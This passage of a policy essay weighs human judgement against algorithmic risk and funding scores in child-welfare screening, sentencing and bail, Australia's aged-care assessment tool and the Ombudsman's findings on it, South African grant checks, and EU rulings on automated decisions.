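Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to do otherwise. For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones, and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where departing from it required approval.

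The workers evidently had other information that pointed to the right decision, perhaps from the caller or from records they looked up themselves. An office that acted on the scores automatically would have acted on the wrong ones too. But in this study, a wrong score is one that differs from what the formula should have produced. The workers caught errors in applying the formula, which doesn't show that they could tell when the formula itself was mistaken.

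*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), which also examines hotline decisions affected by a scoring fault, found no evidence that experienced workers compensated for it better than others. This counts slightly against Vallor's argument about moral skill, which suggests that people who learned the job without a score should be better at noticing when one goes wrong. Noticing this kind of error may depend more on reading the file carefully than on years of practice. Workers also investigated reports about Black and White children at different rates even when the scores were the same, which the paper attributes to differences in exposure to the fault and in other circumstances of the cases.

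To find out whether a score improves decisions, researchers have to follow what happens to the children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field experiment with 4,681 cases, in which teams could consult a score for a randomly chosen set of families. The researchers had reason to think that investigators were often investigating the wrong families, because most children in California with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Without the score, Black, Hispanic, female and poor children later suffered more harm than other children. When teams had the score, these gaps halved, and teams needlessly investigated fewer Black children at low risk.

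*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County that randomised access to a risk score across 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who had the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, but treated lower-risk children much as before. Similarly, caseworkers in the Douglas County recordings took notice mainly of extreme scores. In Northampton, fewer reports of maltreatment followed, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had widened.

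The fall in later reports is encouraging, but it is also a proxy. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might have reported, so placing more children would tend to reduce reports even if some of those children were worse off. Whether a placement was right depends on what the child lost by leaving home, which a count of reports doesn't measure.

### Judges who show mercy and judges who guess

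Virginia gave its judges risk scores to help them sentence people convicted of felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

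Age was part of the reason. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score. But judges have long been lenient with young defendants because they think young people are less to blame, and they remained lenient when the score rated those defendants high-risk.

Here the judges were plainly considering a goal that the score left out, and they could have done so without disputing its forecast. A researcher with only the scores and the reoffending records would count their leniency as a mistake, and Stevenson and Doleac think that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' errors for this reason. Whether the leniency was right depends on what punishment is for. It is easier to defend if sentences should match blame than if prison exists mainly to protect the public.

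Errors are easier to identify in bail decisions, because American judges mainly have to consider whether a defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble until the trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when overruling it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have overreacted less to striking events.

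In a court with 20 judges, one might expect two to improve on the algorithm's forecasts by overruling it. Letting every judge overrule it would generally make the forecasts worse, but forbidding it would waste what those two know. The court would do best to identify them by keeping the kind of record Meehl wanted, of how often people are right when they claim to know better. Officials who overrule the algorithm for another reason, such as mercy, need a different check, because in that record each young defendant who reoffended would count against a merciful judge.

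### From an interview to a funding level in Australia

Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for help so that older Australians can stay out of residential care. An assessor interviews each applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital form about physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. An algorithm then uses the answers to assign one of eight funding levels. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, the lowest level is worth A$10,731 a year and the highest A$78,106. Another algorithm rates how urgently the applicant needs help, which determines how long they wait.

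The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based. Its designers could have assessed many people, recorded the care they received and found out which services led to good results, but the Hindustan Times article says there is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person would need, given various answers. The algorithm therefore contains much human judgement, all of it about applicants the experts had never met.

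The form combines 11 established questionnaires, and according to the article, their errors compound. If each questionnaire were correct for 95 per cent of people, and the errors were unrelated, all 11 would be correct for only 57 per cent. This calculation overstates the problem if the algorithm mainly adds up points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The problem is more serious if the rules branch, so that one wrong answer, such as one about memory, sends a person down a different path. Being placed one level too high or too low changes a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

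### Why assessors lost the power to overrule

Under the new programme, an assessor who thinks the level is wrong cannot replace it. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the department's reasons are that funds are limited and that standard rules share them out consistently and fairly. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include an email of 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the programme began, in which officials settled a list of points on override.

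Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm. Aged Care Guide reports that Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts. Aged Care Guide also reports that the department didn't consult care providers or consumer advocates before it removed the override.

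Consistency is an advantage, and the research on bail judges gives the department a reasonable argument. If most assessors' exceptions would be no better than random, allowing them would make an applicant's funding depend on which assessor visited her. But a rule gives consistent results only if assessors record the same needs in the same way. Two assessors may write different things about a widow who takes all morning to dress, and the algorithm will then calculate different amounts of funding for her.

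A ban on overriding scores may also move discretion into the interview. Zouridis and colleagues report that officials elsewhere kept some influence through what they entered into the system. An Australian assessor who can't change a level could still describe a client's needs more generously. The department could look for this by checking whether unusually many people score just above the points where funding rises. Until October 2026 assessors would have had to guess where those points were, because the department hadn't published the rules. Publishing them helps applicants challenge a result but also makes it easier for assessors to slant the answers.

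Moving 10,000 people up one level would add between A$53 million and A$200 million a year to the support they could claim. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* gives the aged care budget as A$44 billion, so the government could afford a moderate number of overrides. But more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, and money spent on raising one person's level could have gone to someone in the queue. Dawes made the same point about exceptions in university admissions.

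It isn't clear that a lack of money limited care. Rebekha Sharkie, a member of parliament, said the government had spent A$1.4 billion less than planned in the previous financial year. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers that couldn't expand fast enough. If he is right, there were too few carers, and a higher funding level might not have bought anyone more hours. In either case, limited resources are a reason to control the total number of overrides, which the government could do with a fixed reserve, without forbidding them.

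### What the Ombudsman found and did not test

By April 2026, families, assessors and campaigners had made hundreds of complaints, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight and accessible review. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted that the inquiry covered complaints about the tool, not the tool itself. *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), from MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned that such an inquiry might miss the main problem.

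In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's results. He called the tool a "technological black box". The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but he thought it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use this information to reproduce anyone's result. EconoTimes reports that he also found the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt. One called for plain explanations, a route to review and published rules, and the other for a body to audit automated decisions.

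The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. But Aged Care Guide reports evidence to a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction. These accounts may be compatible, because the Ombudsman found that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. He also found that the government's public statements gave the impression that the trials and consultations concerned the current version, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian.

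Some of his criticisms concern the assessors. The department hadn't checked that all of them had the clinical qualifications they needed, or made sure that the firms employing them met their quality-control duties. This weakens the department's case for consistency, and also the case for an override, because an unqualified assessor is a poor choice to hold that power. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* adds that the department made too little use of complaints to find faults.

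Anderson concluded that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his view that the department had failed, and was perhaps still failing, to understand important parts of the law it had created. In the first section's terms, moral judgement had moved from assessors to the department, but the department may not have exercised much of it. The data scientists whom Passi and Barocas observed may not have exercised much either.

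The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Socialmag describes one complaint from the report, in which a family said their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten or eleven months despite serious needs. The complaint illustrates the harm a wrong priority could cause, but it doesn't show that an assessor free to set her priority would have done better.

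The most important of Anderson's ten recommendations is that the law should let the officials who sign the decisions replace a result with their own decision if it is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. An assessor who says that a level is clinically inappropriate is usually claiming that the person needs more care than the algorithm predicts, and a department could check her record. "Best interests" is a wider ground, which would let the assessor in the imaginary scheme argue that the widow should get back to her choir even if that had no effect on her health.

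### Parliament and the minister

A Senate committee had reached a similar view, Head Topics reports. In an interim report with 19 recommendations, the committee asked the government to change the law so that a person could intervene during an assessment. Senators argued that the algorithms often underestimated people's needs. The committee's chair, a Green, and the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, supported the change.

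Ruston had already introduced a bill to restore the override. According to HelloCare (2026), it would let assessors vary a result they considered inaccurate in their clinical judgement, require notices to applicants to explain how the tool had been used, and allow anyone assessed since November 2025 to ask for a new assessment. The bill passed the Senate, but Aged Care Insite reports that the Labor government then moved to shut down debate on it.

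The government has offered reviews instead. In July it announced a procedure for assessors to refer results they think are wrong to the department. Anderson doubted this would be enough. On 16 October it announced a stronger review of certain decisions, and it expects a route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also promised an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, to be published in the first half of 2027. The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026) reports that in a television interview on 27 October, the day after the Ombudsman's report, Rae accepted that the system "is not always getting it right" but declined to adopt a broad override.

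A review for exceptional circumstances would help someone with a rare disease that the form describes badly, but it would do little for a widow who dresses slowly, because her difficulty is common. If the rules give too few points for such a difficulty, thousands of applicants will lose a little each, and none will qualify for the review. Letting assessors override the score would help more of these people, though one assessor at a time, and the department would learn that the rule was wrong only if it recorded and read the assessors' reasons.

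### Where judgement remained

The system left judgement at some stages and barred it at others:

| Stage | Judgement that remained |
|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Experts estimated the support that different answers called for, and the department chose how to use their estimates |
| Interview | The assessor decides what to ask further and how to record the answers |
| Funding level and priority | None for the assessor |
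| Support plan | The assessor helps to prepare the plan and approves some services, within limits set by the result |
| Review | A reviewer can look at the decision again if the applicant asks |

The third row is probably among the clearest cases of replacement in a public service, although it covers only one stage. Nobody who has met the applicant decides how much help she gets, and the law would not allow them to. The experts' earlier estimates determine the amount, so judgement has also been relocated. But when the experts estimate what an answer is worth, they can't take into account that this applicant's daughter is about to move away.

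In this case, assessors were among the first to complain, which counts against the idea that assessors who work with a score stop noticing what it leaves out. They could still tell when a result looked wrong and had lost only the power to act on it. Their complaints are also weak evidence that they had not, so far, redefined need to match the score, since an assessor who had come to mean "level 4" by "what she needs" would have had no reason to complain.

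### When a score counts as the decision

South Africa has gone further than Australia by leaving out the interview. Millions of people receive its Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 a month. Computers check each applicant against government databases and disqualify her if more than R624 enters her bank account in a month. A woman whose brother sends her R700 for a funeral can lose the grant, although she has no income in any ordinary sense.

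In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the rules unlawful, including the requirement to apply online, the broad definition of income, and an appeal procedure that excluded new evidence. The government sought leave to appeal the ruling. Without new evidence, an applicant's appeal is little use, because the complaint is usually that the database has left something out. The Australian applicant can at least explain the equivalent of the R700 to an assessor before the calculation.

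Most systems lie between these two and Douglas County, with an official who could in principle disagree with the score. European courts have had to decide whether such an official's signature is enough to stop a decision from counting as automated. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who could not get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her only general information and maintained that the lender made the decision.

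In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court was worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's decision counted. A lender usually can't explain a score that another company calculated, so the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation.

On this test, the Australian funding level would obviously count as an automated decision, even though an assessor may spend an hour or more with the applicant. The Douglas County score would not, because the caseworkers paid it so little attention. A lender that follows the score 95 per cent of the time is a harder case between these two, because it may be drawing strongly on the score or may have looked at each file and agreed. To tell which, a court would need to know what the lender does when the score conflicts with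 the rest of the file. *Don't blame me* warns that an official can have a choice in theory but not in practice. France's Defender of Rights, whom Socialmag cites, similarly says that human control has to be real and meaningful.

The ruling doesn't forbid such scores, because Article 22 permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a person has explicitly agreed to, or that the law authorises with suitable safeguards. An EU country could therefore pass a law similar to Australia's if it protected applicants well enough. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their own data led to the result, and that a complicated formula is not enough. If Australia had the same rule, the department would have owed applicants this explanation as well as the published algorithm.

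Lawmakers have since moved towards allowing more automation, in ways that rely heavily on how objections are handled. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most automated decisions that don't rely on sensitive data, as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene. It treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

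### What an inquiry that starts from complaints can find

Few applicants object. About 800 older Australians had asked for a review when the Hindustan Times article appeared. Aged Care Guide gives the results of some of these requests. Applicants withdrew 215, and another 102 had no legal standing. Of the 224 decisions that reviewers ruled on, they affirmed 92 and changed or set aside 132 (59 per cent).

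That figure can't be used as an error rate. People ask for a review when they think they will win, and those who withdrew may have had weak cases. But someone who is confused, isolated or exhausted may accept a bad result because she can't face the paperwork. The widow might never find out that slow dressing should have counted. People who got too much funding have no reason to complain, so complaints reveal only the errors that left people with too little. A changed decision may also mean that the assessor recorded an answer wrongly, in which case the algorithm did what it should.

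An inquiry that begins with complaints is much better at establishing what the rules allow. The law barred assessors from changing any applicant's result, whether or not she complained, so Anderson didn't need a sample to show it. He didn't need one for his findings about unpublished rules and unchecked qualifications either. These findings are strong evidence about how the department set the system up, but they don't show whether older people would have been better off if assessors had made the decisions themselves.

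The independent review could measure how often clinicians disagree with the algorithm by drawing 500 assessments at random and having clinicians visit the applicants without knowing what levels it had assigned. If they disagreed with it in 10 per cent of cases, the rate across all assessments would probably be between about 7 and 13 per cent. The review would also learn whether the algorithm's errors mostly set levels too low, as critics suspect. It should send two clinicians to each person, because they may disagree with each other as often as with the algorithm.

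A comparison can also arise by accident, as it did in the large American county that Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied, where computers could display a risk score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. Their data covered about 130,000 observations of children in referrals between 2020 and 2023, including the great majority that presumably never led to a complaint. Australia offers no such comparison because it removed the override everywhere on the same day.

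The department could still create a useful record by asking each assessor, before she sees the result, to write down the level she would choose. This would take about a minute per interview. The department could then see which assessors disagree with the algorithm, about whom and in which direction, and could follow some of those applicants to learn who was right. The assessors would also keep practising a decision they no longer make. Without such a record, if assessors complain less, the department could not tell whether the algorithm has improved or its staff have lost the skill that Vallor worries about.
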